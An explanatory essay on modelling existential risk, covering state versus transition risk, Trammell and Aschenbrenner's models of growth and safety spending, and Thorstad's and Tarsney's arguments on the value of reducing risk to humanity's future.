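Compton's three in a million was the risk of doing something once, so it had no definite yearly equivalent. This kind of risk is called transition risk, as opposed to state risk, which builds up over time. Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called transition risk "step risk". The wiki entry *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of state risk. If nobody deflects them, an impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029. But the total risk of a transition doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes.

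A yearly figure therefore suits only state risk. Suppose a transition carries a 5% risk however long it takes. That comes to 0.51% a year if the transition takes ten years, and 0.05% a year if it takes a century. Humanity has a 95% chance of surviving the transition in both cases, even though the yearly risk is ten times lower in the second.

Even for state risk, comparing two periods requires knowing how long each lasts as well as its yearly risk. A risk of 0.2% a year for 100 years leaves about an 82% chance of survival, while 0.3% a year for 50 years leaves about 86%, so the period with the higher yearly risk is safer to get through. But the shorter period is the better path over the full century only if the risk in the following 50 years is below 0.1% a year. At 0.1%, the two paths are equally safe.

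The wiki entry associates natural risks with states and human-made risks with transitions. It concludes that most existential risk comes from transitions, because most of it is human-made. This doesn't follow, since people can also create lasting dangers. But if unaligned AI is a transition risk, the conclusion may still be right on Ord's estimates, because unaligned AI alone accounts for more than half of his total.

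### Getting through dangerous technology faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner turned the point about duration into a formal model in the December 2024 version of their paper. They first assume that the hazard rate, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. Each level includes dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, and protective ones, such as detecting new diseases. Technology keeps advancing without limit, and the hazard is never zero. The chance of surviving to date t is the usual exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ ds). Over an endless future the integral becomes X, the whole area under the hazard curve, and humanity can avoid a human-made catastrophe forever only if X is finite. (They leave natural risk out.)

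Their main step is to add up the same area by level of technology instead of by year:

X = ∫ δ(A) × 1/(dA/dt) dA

Here dA/dt is the speed of progress, so 1/(dA/dt) is the time society spends at each level of technology. Faster progress shortens that time without changing the yearly risk at each level. If a range of levels carries a risk of 0.2% a year and normally takes 100 years to cross, doubling the speed raises the chance of surviving it from 82% to 90%. Bostrom had made the same point informally.

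If a sudden advance takes society from a level with a risk of 0.1% a year to one with 0.3%, yearly risk triples immediately, and people living through the acceleration might well think it had made them less safe. But society would have reached the second level anyway, and it avoids the risk of the years in between. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in their slides for a January 2025 talk that people who care mainly about the short term could still have a reason to slow technology down.

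The advance has to last. If society briefly adopts a more dangerous level of technology and then returns to its old path, it has only added risk.

If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain eventually, and faster progress can't make it more likely. A permanent acceleration might even prevent it. For example, suppose the hazard is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology grows in proportion to time, the hazard falls as 1/t and catastrophe is still certain, but if it grows with the square of time, the hazard falls as 1/t² and humanity has a chance of lasting forever.

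By contrast, a society that stagnates at any level with a positive hazard keeps that hazard forever, so X is infinite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through nuclear standoffs and dangerous biotechnology again. If such disasters happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

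"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. A society that stopped at a risk of 1 in a million a year would have an even chance of lasting 693,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that when long-run survival is impossible anyway, acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy by ending a long period of low risk.

A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion of the argument, suspected that the argument fails if risk peaks high enough. Suppose risk today is 0.01% a year, and the only way forward is through a century at 2% a year, after which risk vanishes. Humanity would have about a 13% chance of getting through. If it stopped where it is, its chance of survival would stay above 13% for roughly 20,000 years, so someone who cares only about the next few thousand years should want to stop. But if humanity is going through the peak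 anyway, it should go quickly, however high the peak is. In this example, cutting the century to 50 years would raise the chance of getting through to 36%.

### When safety runs on its own clock

All of this assumes that everything affecting risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample. The hazard is A × x, where x = 1/(1 + t)² falls as safety policies and tools improve on a fixed schedule. Technology only adds danger, and accelerating it doesn't make x fall faster.

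If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the hazard falls as (1 + t)^(−1.5) and its sum is finite. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard falls only as (1 + t)^(−0.5) and its sum is infinite. Suppose both paths start at a risk of 1% a year. Humanity then has a 98% chance of never failing on the slower path, but on the faster path it will certainly fail eventually and has only a 50% chance of lasting about 1,270 years.

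Real acceleration is probably somewhere between the two cases. Faster progress in biology brings both new vaccines and new ways to make pathogens sooner, but treaties and public institutions don't necessarily improve faster too. Society can also choose what to speed up. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner say, promoting vaccines while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well reduce pandemic risk more than any change to the overall speed of research.

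### Why a richer society might buy more safety

The first model gives no reason to expect later technology to be safer. In their second, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let technology become ever more dangerous and ask whether policy could make up for it. A planner chooses x, now the fraction of potential consumption that people actually consume. Society gives up the rest for safety, by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning risky products. Consumption is C = Ax, and the hazard is

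δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale of the hazard, α is how strongly the hazard rises with technology, and β is how strongly it falls when people give up consumption. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard if x stays the same, and halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and put the entire gain into safety would therefore halve the hazard without consuming less.

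They need β to exceed α, because otherwise even putting every gain into safety would not reduce risk, and society could survive only by letting consumption fall towards zero. They also assume β is above 1, so each further sacrifice adds less safety than the one before.

How much safety the planner buys depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At a γ of 1.5, a society that consumes four times as much values one more unit an eighth as highly. The planner gives up consumption until the last bit costs as much as the protection it buys. Once safety spending has begun, this leads to a simple rule:

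δ = C^(1−γ) / (βv)

where v is the value of civilisation's future, discounted at whatever rate the planner uses. What happens in the long run depends on whether γ is above 1:

- **γ above 1.** The value of the future approaches a ceiling while C^(1−γ) falls towards zero, so the hazard falls exponentially. Humanity has some chance of surviving forever.
- **γ equal to 1.** The hazard falls only as 1/t, which is too slow, and catastrophe is certain eventually.
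- **γ below 1.** The value of the future grows as fast as C^(1−γ), so the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. Catastrophe is again certain.

Early on, people are poor, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and risk rises with technology. Later, extra consumption matters less and there is a more valuable future to protect, so the planner gives up some consumption and risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution, which rises and then falls as a country develops. The curve would explain why humanity might be living through a time of perils. Thorstad complains that people usually assert this idea without much argument.

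In the simulation, which starts in 1949, yearly risk reaches about 0.1% in 2024, peaks at a little under 0.2% around 2049 and then declines. From 2024 onwards, humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself. If yearly risk stayed at its 2024 level forever, that chance would be zero. When risk falls back to 0.1% after the peak, humanity faces the same yearly risk as in 2024, but its chance of never destroying itself is much higher because the most dangerous period has passed.

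Acceleration helps slightly in this model too. A sudden ten-year leap in 2024 would immediately raise yearly risk from 0.1% to about 0.12%, but increase the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points. A sustained acceleration can also make people safer before it makes them richer, because the prospect of a better future gives the planner more reason to protect it. With the simulation's values, humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time.

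The result depends heavily on γ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a central estimate of 1.5 from macroeconomics, where estimates above 1 are common. But those estimates describe how people value consumption, and the model also uses γ to describe how a whole civilisation trades consumption against extinction over thousands of years.

An even bigger assumption is that somebody is making this trade sensibly. Aschenbrenner shared an early draft on the Effective Altruism Forum as leopold (2019), *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, and a commenter objected that fear of rivals drives dangerous spending, not low consumption. This seems right about nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union did not build their arsenals because their citizens were too poor to afford safety, and getting richer would have let both sides build more. Aschenbrenner was also less optimistic in an early draft,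 where he warned that averting catastrophe may be impossible if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish quickly.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy could reduce or reverse their result, but they argue that the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. They do not oppose regulation, since growth makes people safer in their model largely by leading to strict regulation sooner.

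### When the danger lies in the change itself

The danger considered so far comes from having a technology, but it could instead come from developing one, as with a risky virology experiment or an AI system whose effects are immediate but unknown. To cover this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). With policy fixed, doubling the speed doubles yearly risk if ζ is 1 and quadruples it if ζ is 2. Doubling the speed also halves the time spent at each level of technology, so the risk over a given stretch of progress is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1.

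In the opening example, if doubling the speed turns 100 years at 0.2% into 50 years at 0.3%, ζ is about 0.58. The table shows the same stretch of technology with other values. Each cell gives the yearly risk, then the chance of getting through.

| ζ | Half speed, 200 years | Normal speed, 100 years | Double speed, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | 0.2%, 67% | 0.2%, 82% | 0.2%, 90% |
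| 0.58 | 0.13%, 77% | 0.2%, 82% | 0.3%, 86% |
| 1 | 0.1%, 82% | 0.2%, 82% | 0.4%, 82% |
| 2 | 0.05%, 90% | 0.2%, 82% | 0.8%, 67% |

When ζ is 1, each experiment carries the same risk whether or not others are running at the same time, so speed doesn't change the total risk. The economist Charles Jones uses this assumption in his "Russian roulette" model, where each new technology is another pull of the trigger. When ζ is above 1, hurrying makes each step more dangerous. That could happen if people learn from one experiment how to do the next one safely.

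If all the risk comes from development, stagnation is the safest path, because a society that develops nothing new faces no risk. Slowing down is not a partial form of stopping, because a society that slows down still takes every later step.

Policy can change these results. In the same model, once the planner has begun spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, that limit is 5, so even development that becomes much more dangerous when hurried could be safer at a faster pace. This depends on the convenient assumption that the same spending protects against every experiment running at the time. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works this way, since one system can catch leaks from many laboratories, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this part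 is in no sense a thorough study, and the limit of 5 should carry little weight.

In the revised paper of December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the safest speed is typically above zero and may easily be high. For example, suppose half of the 0.2% yearly risk at normal speed is state risk and half is transition risk with a ζ of 2. Normal speed is then safest, with an 82% chance of getting through. Doubling the speed halves the accumulated state risk but doubles the accumulated transition risk, and the chance falls to 78%. Halving the speed does the reverse and also gives 78%. If the transition risk were a quarter as large, the safest speed would be twice as fast.

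2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the revised paper, concludes that risk "is outrun". But it also quotes a passage according to which the safest growth rate can be finite when transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed. Above that rate, faster growth adds risk. The paper does support the narrower claim that some progress is safer than none whenever there is any state risk.

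According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), AI developers face both kinds of risk. State risk builds up each month that a dangerous model is in use, and transition risk builds up with each gain in capability. Slowing development adds to state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. During a pause, transition risk stops building up, but state risk continues to grow.

Gan also assumes that safety research makes every later model less dangerous, so delay can reduce risk by giving safety knowledge time to grow. Without that growth, waiting would only add state risk. His scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if AI goes at full speed from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. In one policy, the developer first puts all its computing power into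 safety research, then resumes development at the original pace. This leaves an 8% risk even if safety research is only about as productive as it must be for the policy's guarantees on both risk and delay to hold.

The same group proposes capping each company's existential risk at 1% a month. This limits the risk per month, but part of the risk comes from the transition as a whole. A company running exactly at the cap would have a total risk of 17% after 18 months and 26% after 30, so it could comply every month of a slower transition and still create more risk overall. A cap on total risk over the whole transition would avoid this.

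### The boat and the sail

Participants in a long forum exchange about Thorstad's work debated whether human-made risk is mostly state risk or transition risk. One compared state risk to the chance of randomly falling off a boat, and transition risk to the chance of falling in while raising the sail. The sail has to be raised only once, so being unsure when that will happen is no reason to expect the risk to stay high forever.

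His example assumes that raising the sail carries a 50% risk, that there is essentially no other danger, and that nobody knows when the attempt will come. He puts the chance of an attempt at 1 in 3 in the next century. If none happens, the chance is 1 in 4 in the following century, then 1 in 5, and so on. The risk of catastrophe is therefore 1 in 6 over the next century, and humanity has an even chance of surviving indefinitely. Both numbers happen to match Ord's. If the 1 in 6 were instead a state risk that recurred every century, humanity would have a 1 in 83 million chance of lasting 10,000 years, compared with 51% in the sail example.

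A risk per century is also hard to interpret here, and a single figure for a given century would be of little use to the people living in it. Seen from today, the chance of falling in during the hundredth century is about 0.01%. For people who reach that century and see that the sail is still down, the chance is about 0.5%. If the sail is already up, it is zero.

Another participant thought the metaphor was more misleading than helpful. He argued that society has always been in transition, so someone who expects the next transition to be the last dangerous one should argue for that directly. He pointed to nuclear weapons, whose invention was a transition but left a permanent danger that rises and falls with international politics. Future technologies could do the same, and he thought state risk had long increased as technology developed.

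The first participant agreed about nuclear weapons but maintained that most AI risk comes from the transition. He added that if no achievable way of organising society makes risk very low, humanity is unlikely to have a very long future whatever it does, so what matters is whether there is any chance of reaching a society where risk is that low. His critic asked why risk had to become very low, when it might settle at something like 1%. The first participant replied that it might, and that humanity could then still have a decently long future, but not a vast one. By the end they agreed that a gradual decline in state risk would have the same effect as a single successful transition.

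A third participant argued that even nuclear risk looks like a transition over a longer period, because the area that the world's arsenals could destroy has shrunk. He put the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 per century implies a yearly risk more than a million times higher, although it also covers catastrophes that leave survivors. The critic's example is strong if Ord's estimate is right, but if the lower figure is right, nuclear weapons left almost no lasting extinction risk.

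The critic is right that calling something a transition doesn't show that safety follows. A transition can be dangerous and also leave a danger behind. Suppose one carries a 5% risk and leaves a state risk of 0.01% a year. After about 500 years, the state risk will have reduced humanity's chance of survival by as much as the transition did. Anyone who estimates only the risk of the transition therefore also has to say how much risk remains afterwards.

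### Comparing two eras

If all risk is state risk, yearly rates correctly rank two eras of equal length. They also measure how much danger people in each era face each year. For eras of different lengths, the comparison has to include how long each one lasts and what comes next.

If all risk comes from transitions, an era's total risk depends on how many transitions occur in it and how dangerous they are, regardless of its length. Postponing a dangerous transition keeps yearly risk low in the meantime, but it reduces total risk only if people later abandon the transition or use the extra time to make it safer.

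When an era has both state risk and transitions, its overall chance of survival is the chance of surviving the state risk multiplied by the chance of surviving each transition. An era with a state risk of 0.2% a year for a century and no transitions has an 82% chance of survival. Another era of the same length has a state risk of only 0.05% a year but goes through two transitions with a 10% risk each. Its chance of survival is 77%, although it is much safer in any year without a transition.

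The civilisation at 0.1% a year has a 9.5% risk over a century on any of these views. If all of that risk comes from one final transition that leaves no danger behind, the civilisation has a 90.5% chance of lasting indefinitely. If it is a state risk that never falls, or if every century brings another transition as dangerous as the last, the civilisation will almost certainly fail within 10,000 years.

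## How yearly risk changes the value of the future

Two civilisations may both be almost certain to fail within 10,000 years and still differ greatly in how much good they achieve before then. This difference shows up in expected value, which adds up the value of every century weighted by the chance of surviving it, but not in their chances of lasting 10,000 years.

Ord devised the simplest model of this kind, Tom Adamczewski set it out at greater length, and Thorstad builds on it in *High risk, low reward*. Every century has the same value, v, and the same existential risk, r. All existential catastrophes are extinctions, so nothing of value comes afterwards. Humanity has a probability of 1 − r of getting through the first century, (1 − r)² of getting through the first two, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

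v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, the value of four centuries that humanity is certain to survive. At 1% per century, it is worth 99v. A civilisation with a yearly risk of 0.1% has a 9.5% risk per century, so its future is worth 9.5v. When the risk is small, halving it roughly doubles the value of the future, and reducing it further always adds value, however low it already is.

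### What one safer century is worth

Suppose people cut the risk in their own century by a fraction f, and every later century stays at r. Their chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If they survive, they get the value of this century, v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The cut is therefore worth

fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whatever the initial level of risk, so a fall from 20% to 10% is worth the same as a fall from 2% to 1%. In the more dangerous world, the cut is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the future it would save is shorter in expectation, and the two effects cancel exactly.

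Cutting risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth more when risk is low. A cut of d from a risk of r is worth dv/r. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v if the risk is 20% per century, but v if it is 1%.

Thorstad uses these results to argue against people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. In this model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one century. That is small compared with the estimates in much of the literature, but large by any ordinary standard. Cutting this century's risk by 1% of its present level would be worth a year of everything people value.

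The cancellation also depends on this century's risk being the same as later risk. If they differ, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × (risk now) × v ÷ (later risk). If the risk is 20% this century and 1% in every later century, halving this century's risk is worth 10v, compared with 0.5v when the risks are equal. The value of the cut therefore rises with present risk and falls with later risk.

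Thorstad tries several other changes to the model, including letting later centuries be better than this one. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the Nth century is worth N, N² or N³ times as much as the present one.

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear (N) | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic (N²) | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
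| Cubic (N³) | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

If each century is more valuable than the last, the future's expected value rises at every level of risk. It rises least when risk is high, because humanity is then unlikely to reach the most valuable centuries. If value grew by a fixed percentage each century, fast enough to outpace the risk, the expected value would be infinite. Thorstad thinks such growth can't last. At 2.1% a year, income per person would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries.

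He also calculates that permanently lowering the risk in every century by a fraction f is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth is worth 0.56v, and cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45v.

### What a generation controls

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that writers should measure efforts to reduce risk by period risk, the risk within a single period such as a century, because a generation can control it. Total risk depends on people in thousands or millions of later centuries. If the target is one in a million per century and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, 100,000 later generations would have to reduce their own risk to zero to make up for it. They might not want to, because safety may be expensive, each generation bears only a small part of the loss from extinction, and nobody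 alive now can punish people 3,000 years from now for taking more risk.

His main example is Bostrom's billion-year scenario. With a billion people alive at a time, it contains 10^16 lives, and Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by 10^−8 would be worth at least 100 million lives. On Thorstad's reading, as explained earlier, humanity must have at least a 10^−8 chance of surviving all 10 million centuries. For a constant risk, that requires

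(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^−8

r ≈ ln(10^8) / 10^7 = 1.84 × 10^−6

However, Bostrom's claim doesn't require such a demanding condition. At a risk of 1.84 in a million per century, humanity would last about 540,000 centuries on average, or 540 trillion lives. That is more than 5 million times the value Bostrom claimed for the cut in risk. Thorstad's condition leaves out most of those lives, because they belong to histories that end long before the billion years are up.

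If the cut instead applies only to this century, it is worth 10^−8 × v/r, where v is a billion lives and r is the risk in each later century.

| Later risk per century | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 63 million |
| Zero | 100 million |

Bostrom's number is therefore about right if humanity will be almost perfectly safe after this century, and 2 million times too high if every century carries a 20% risk. Thorstad is right that the example depends on a very strong unstated assumption. But on this reading, the assumption is about how safe later people will be, and it doesn't require anyone today to reduce risk enormously.

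Total risk is still useful for measuring what a generation achieves. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point lowers total risk by one point multiplied by the chance of surviving all later centuries. Ord estimates a 1 in 6 risk this century and a 50% chance of surviving overall. This implies that humanity, if it survives this century, has about a 60% chance of surviving the later ones, so the cut lowers total risk by about 0.6 points. If every later century had a 20% risk, the cut would not lower total risk, because humanity would eventually go extinct anyway.

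### Background risk and the price of biosecurity

Thorstad applies the same reasoning to the estimates in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1% in relative terms. In Thorstad's reconstruction, they assume that a world that avoids a biological catastrophe will have 10 billion people for the next million years, with no risk of extinction from anything else.

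Thorstad also includes risks other than biological ones. Let b be the biological risk per century and r the total risk per century, including b. A century with 10 billion people contains 10^12 years of life. If the spending lowers b by 1% in every century, it adds 10^12 × 0.01b / [r(r − 0.01b)] years of life. If it lowers b by 1% only in this century, it adds 10^12 × 0.01b / r.

The table shows the cost per year of life saved, with every figure recalculated from the stated risks because two of the published figures don't match the formulas.

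| Biological risk per century | Original method | Total risk 20%, cut in every century | Total risk 20%, cut this century only | Total risk 1%, cut this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13–0.50 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 | $25–50 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $36,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $62,500–3.1 million | $3,100–156,000 |

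(In the last column, the biological risk in the top row stops at 1%, because it can't exceed the total.)

Thorstad compares these costs with those of the best global health programmes, which are about $100 per year of life. If the cut in risk lasts only a century, biosecurity is more cost-effective than those programmes only when biological risk is high and total risk is low. But governments often value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so biosecurity would still pass an ordinary cost-benefit test at several of the higher cost estimates.

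The high costs come from assuming that a 20% risk recurs forever. If risk fell to 0.1% per century after this one, the range of $250–1,000 in the top row would become $1.25–5. At a constant risk of 1% per century, cutting risk in every century costs almost the same as in the original method, but only because 1/r² happens to equal 10,000, the number of centuries in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's million years.

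### Tarsney's threshold

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million to work out how low later risk would have to be for safety spending to do more good than global health spending. Public health programmes would add 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next 1,000 years by 2 in 100 trillion. Tarsney gets this deliberately low figure by supposing that all of humanity, working only on this for 1,000 years, could raise that chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour.

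After 1,000 years, people start settling other stars, spreading in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. In his more modest scenario, each star supports 300 million people. The gain from surviving is

p × ∫ (value on Earth + value per star × stars reached by time t) × e^(−rt) dt

where p is the added chance of survival and r is the yearly rate of events that would cancel the benefit. These are mainly existential catastrophes, but they also include the appearance of another civilisation that would have filled the gap anyway.

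Thorstad reports that the safety spending does more good than the health programmes if r is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.34% per century. The number of stars grows with the cube of time, which makes the integral roughly proportional to 1/r⁴. At 0.1% a year, about 7 times the threshold, the health programmes therefore do roughly 3,000 times as much good as the safety spending. The fourth power also makes the threshold less sensitive to Tarsney's guess about p. If safety spending were 100 times as effective, the threshold would rise only about threefold, to 0.043% a year.

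Thorstad thinks the assumed speed of settlement is too high. He supposes that a colony takes 1,000 years to become crowded enough for people to leave, and that the next star is five light years away. Settlement then spreads at 0.5% of the speed of light, and the threshold falls to 0.00145% a year, or about 0.145% per century. This correction is sensible, but other assumptions can raise the threshold by much more. In Tarsney's other scenario, each star powers computers that run 10^25 happy simulated lives at a time, and the safety spending would be the better choice even if r were as high as Ord's estimate of today's risk.

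Tarsney keeps r constant partly for simplicity. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper notes that he also wants assumptions that count against longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should mainly determine what people do now. The constant rate begins only after 1,000 years, so his model allows for a dangerous period before then.

### If the danger is temporary

The usual reply to Thorstad is that humanity is living through a time of perils. He accepts that this could rescue the case for astronomical value, and works out what it would take. Suppose risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops permanently to a lower level. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

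fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

where V_safe is the value of a future at the lower risk. The first part is never more than v, so any very large value has to come from the second. The table uses a 20% risk during the dangerous period and a cut of a tenth.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
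| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(In the text of his paper, Thorstad gives 160 centuries for two dangerous centuries followed by a 0.1% risk. His own formula and table give 16.)

Each extra dangerous century reduces the second part by a fifth, so a tenfold lower risk afterwards makes up for roughly ten more centuries of danger. Thorstad's lowest later risk, 0.01% per century, is about 1 in a million a year, which is Ord's estimate of natural risk alone. A civilisation that also protected itself against natural disasters could reach a lower risk. At one in a million per century, the cut would be worth about 290v even after 20 dangerous centuries. But a fall to 0.1% a year wouldn't be nearly enough, because the cut would be worth only 0.19v after two dangerous centuries.

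*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends the model to years and to many other patterns of risk. In one example, the risk is 0.22% a year for a century and then 0.01% a year until year 10,000. Halving the risk for five years there is worth about 28.6 years of a world like today's.

The next table shows a much smaller effort, which lowers the risk by a ten-thousandth of its level for five years. The values are in years of present-day life.

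| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Cubic growth in value |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.56 |
| One dangerous period | 0.0089 | 54,600 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 44,100 |

If value stays constant, the effort is 18 times as valuable when a single dangerous period is followed by safety as it is under constant risk. If value grows cubically, it is about 160,000 times as valuable. Adding a second dangerous period reduces the effort's value by less than a fifth. This is reassuring for anyone who expects more than one crisis, provided there are only a few and the time between them is safe.

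Muñoz Morán doubts that many efforts would keep risk down for more than 50 years. A new government may repeal a law, or somebody else might have done the same work later. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* goes further and argues that the benefits of any such effort would probably fade quickly to nothing, as they seem to in global health. It cites with approval another Rethink Priorities model that counts no benefits after 3023. The comparison with global health is weak, though, because preventing an extinction makes a difference until humanity would have died out anyway. How quickly the benefit fades therefore depends on later risk, which is the point in dispute.

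### Will risk fall far enough?

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularised the idea of a time of perils, thought humanity's power had outgrown its wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity will mature and become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a fall in risk of several orders of magnitude. He argues that if countries that each have at least 5% of the world's people merged into a single actor, it would care about at most 20 times as many people as each country did, so reducing risk would be at most 20 times as important to it. But risk could still fall by more than that, since a united world might get rid of its nuclear weapons altogether, which would cut the danger of nuclear war by far more than a factor of 20. Thorstad's other objection, that nobody has shown such unity to be likely, is stronger.

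Growing wealth might also lead people to buy more safety, as in Aschenbrenner's work. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects that in Aschenbrenner's early model the danger comes from consumption, while most people who think risk is high blame technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model largely answers this by making the hazard rise with technology, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's other objections. Safety research can create dangers of its own, since a system that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. And because every country benefits when one of them pays for safety, each has a reason to let others pay.

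Settling space would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates that these make up a tiny part of today's risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a hostile AI system able to take over the Earth. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning, but they are probably thousands of years away, and the argument works only if the dangerous period is short.

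He deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of one system that can manage every other risk. This is a large omission, because Ord attributes more than half of his total risk estimate to unaligned AI. If most of today's danger comes from a single transition, risk could fall steeply without people becoming wiser. Such a system could also be a permanent dictatorship, which would count as an existential catastrophe.

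History provides some evidence both for and against a large fall in risk. Natural risk was very low for at least 200,000 years, so if total risk is now 20% per century, it has already changed enormously at least once and could do so again. But Tarsney points out that people a century ago could hardly have imagined most of the dangers that now seem worst, and later technology may bring others. A large fall is possible, but these arguments don't establish that it will be quick or that risk will stay low.

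### How many people will there be?

All of these models also need a value for each later century. Bostrom and Tarsney base theirs largely on how many people the Earth or the stars could support. Thorstad thinks the value should be based on how many people are likely to be born. Many demographers expect the world's population to peak this century at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then shrink. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project only 20 to 30 billion future births if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, even with no existential risk.

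With 30 billion future lives at stake, Bostrom's 10^−8 cut in existential risk would be worth 300 lives rather than 100 million. Counting future people would make Kent's limit on acceptable risk a few times stricter rather than 10 million times stricter. But it is bold to assume that fertility will stay at 1.66 for many centuries, or that the population will stay at 10 billion for a million years. Thorstad doubts that high-fertility groups or new technology will reverse the decline, although he accepts that the projections could be wrong. He also notes that digital minds programmed to value expansion might be far more likely than people to approach the largest population their resources could support.

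Population also matters for disasters short of extinction. The usual argument for focusing on extinction is that humanity would recover from any smaller disaster. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (working paper 2023, book chapter August 2025), Alexandrie and Eden test this assumption against three models of why people have children.

- **Limited resources.** Survivors of a disaster have more land and other resources each, so they have more children until the population recovers.
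- **Social norms.** Families aim for whatever size their culture favours. If half the population dies, later populations stay half as large as they would have been.
- **Wages and wealth.** Survivors are richer, which encourages them to have children, but they can also earn more by working, which discourages it. In Alexandrie and Eden's calculations, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13%, while larger losses grow over time.

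The last two models also imply that a nuclear war that killed half of all people and destroyed half of all buildings and machines would permanently halve the population. Wages and wealth per person would be unchanged, so survivors would have no economic reason to have larger families. Alexandrie and Eden conclude that preventing such a war could be as cost-effective as preventing extinction. They warn against relying on their exact numbers and accept that limited resources could matter again in the long run.

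A forum summary of the chapter *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* objects that people usually can't buy protection against only one size of disaster. For example, spending on pandemic preparedness reduces the risk of mild, severe and fatal pandemics together. This makes it harder to rank smaller disasters above extinction, and just as hard to do the reverse.

If populations don't recover from catastrophes, existential risk alone understates the danger to the future. Suppose a civilisation has a 1% chance per century of a war that permanently halves its population. This reduces its expected number of future lives by as much as an extra 0.5% risk of extinction per century would. The civilisation could keep its extinction risk below a strict limit and still lose most of the people who might have lived.

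### From value to an acceptable level

Thorstad's result implies that a high-risk world is much worse than a low-risk one, though it is easy to mistake for an argument that high risk is acceptable. Cutting risk by one percentage point is worth less in a world at 20% per century than in a world at 1%, but the first world's future is worth only 4v, compared with 99v for the second.

The method estimates the benefit of reducing risk, which people then have to compare with the cost, but it sets no cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable risk. The benefit depends heavily on how long the reduction lasts. If the civilisation at 0.1% a year halved its risk for one century, it would gain half a century's worth of value. Halving the risk permanently would raise the value of its future from 9.5v to about 20v, so the change would be worth making even if every later century were half as good. These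 figures treat the later rate as known, which nobody can justify for the distant future.

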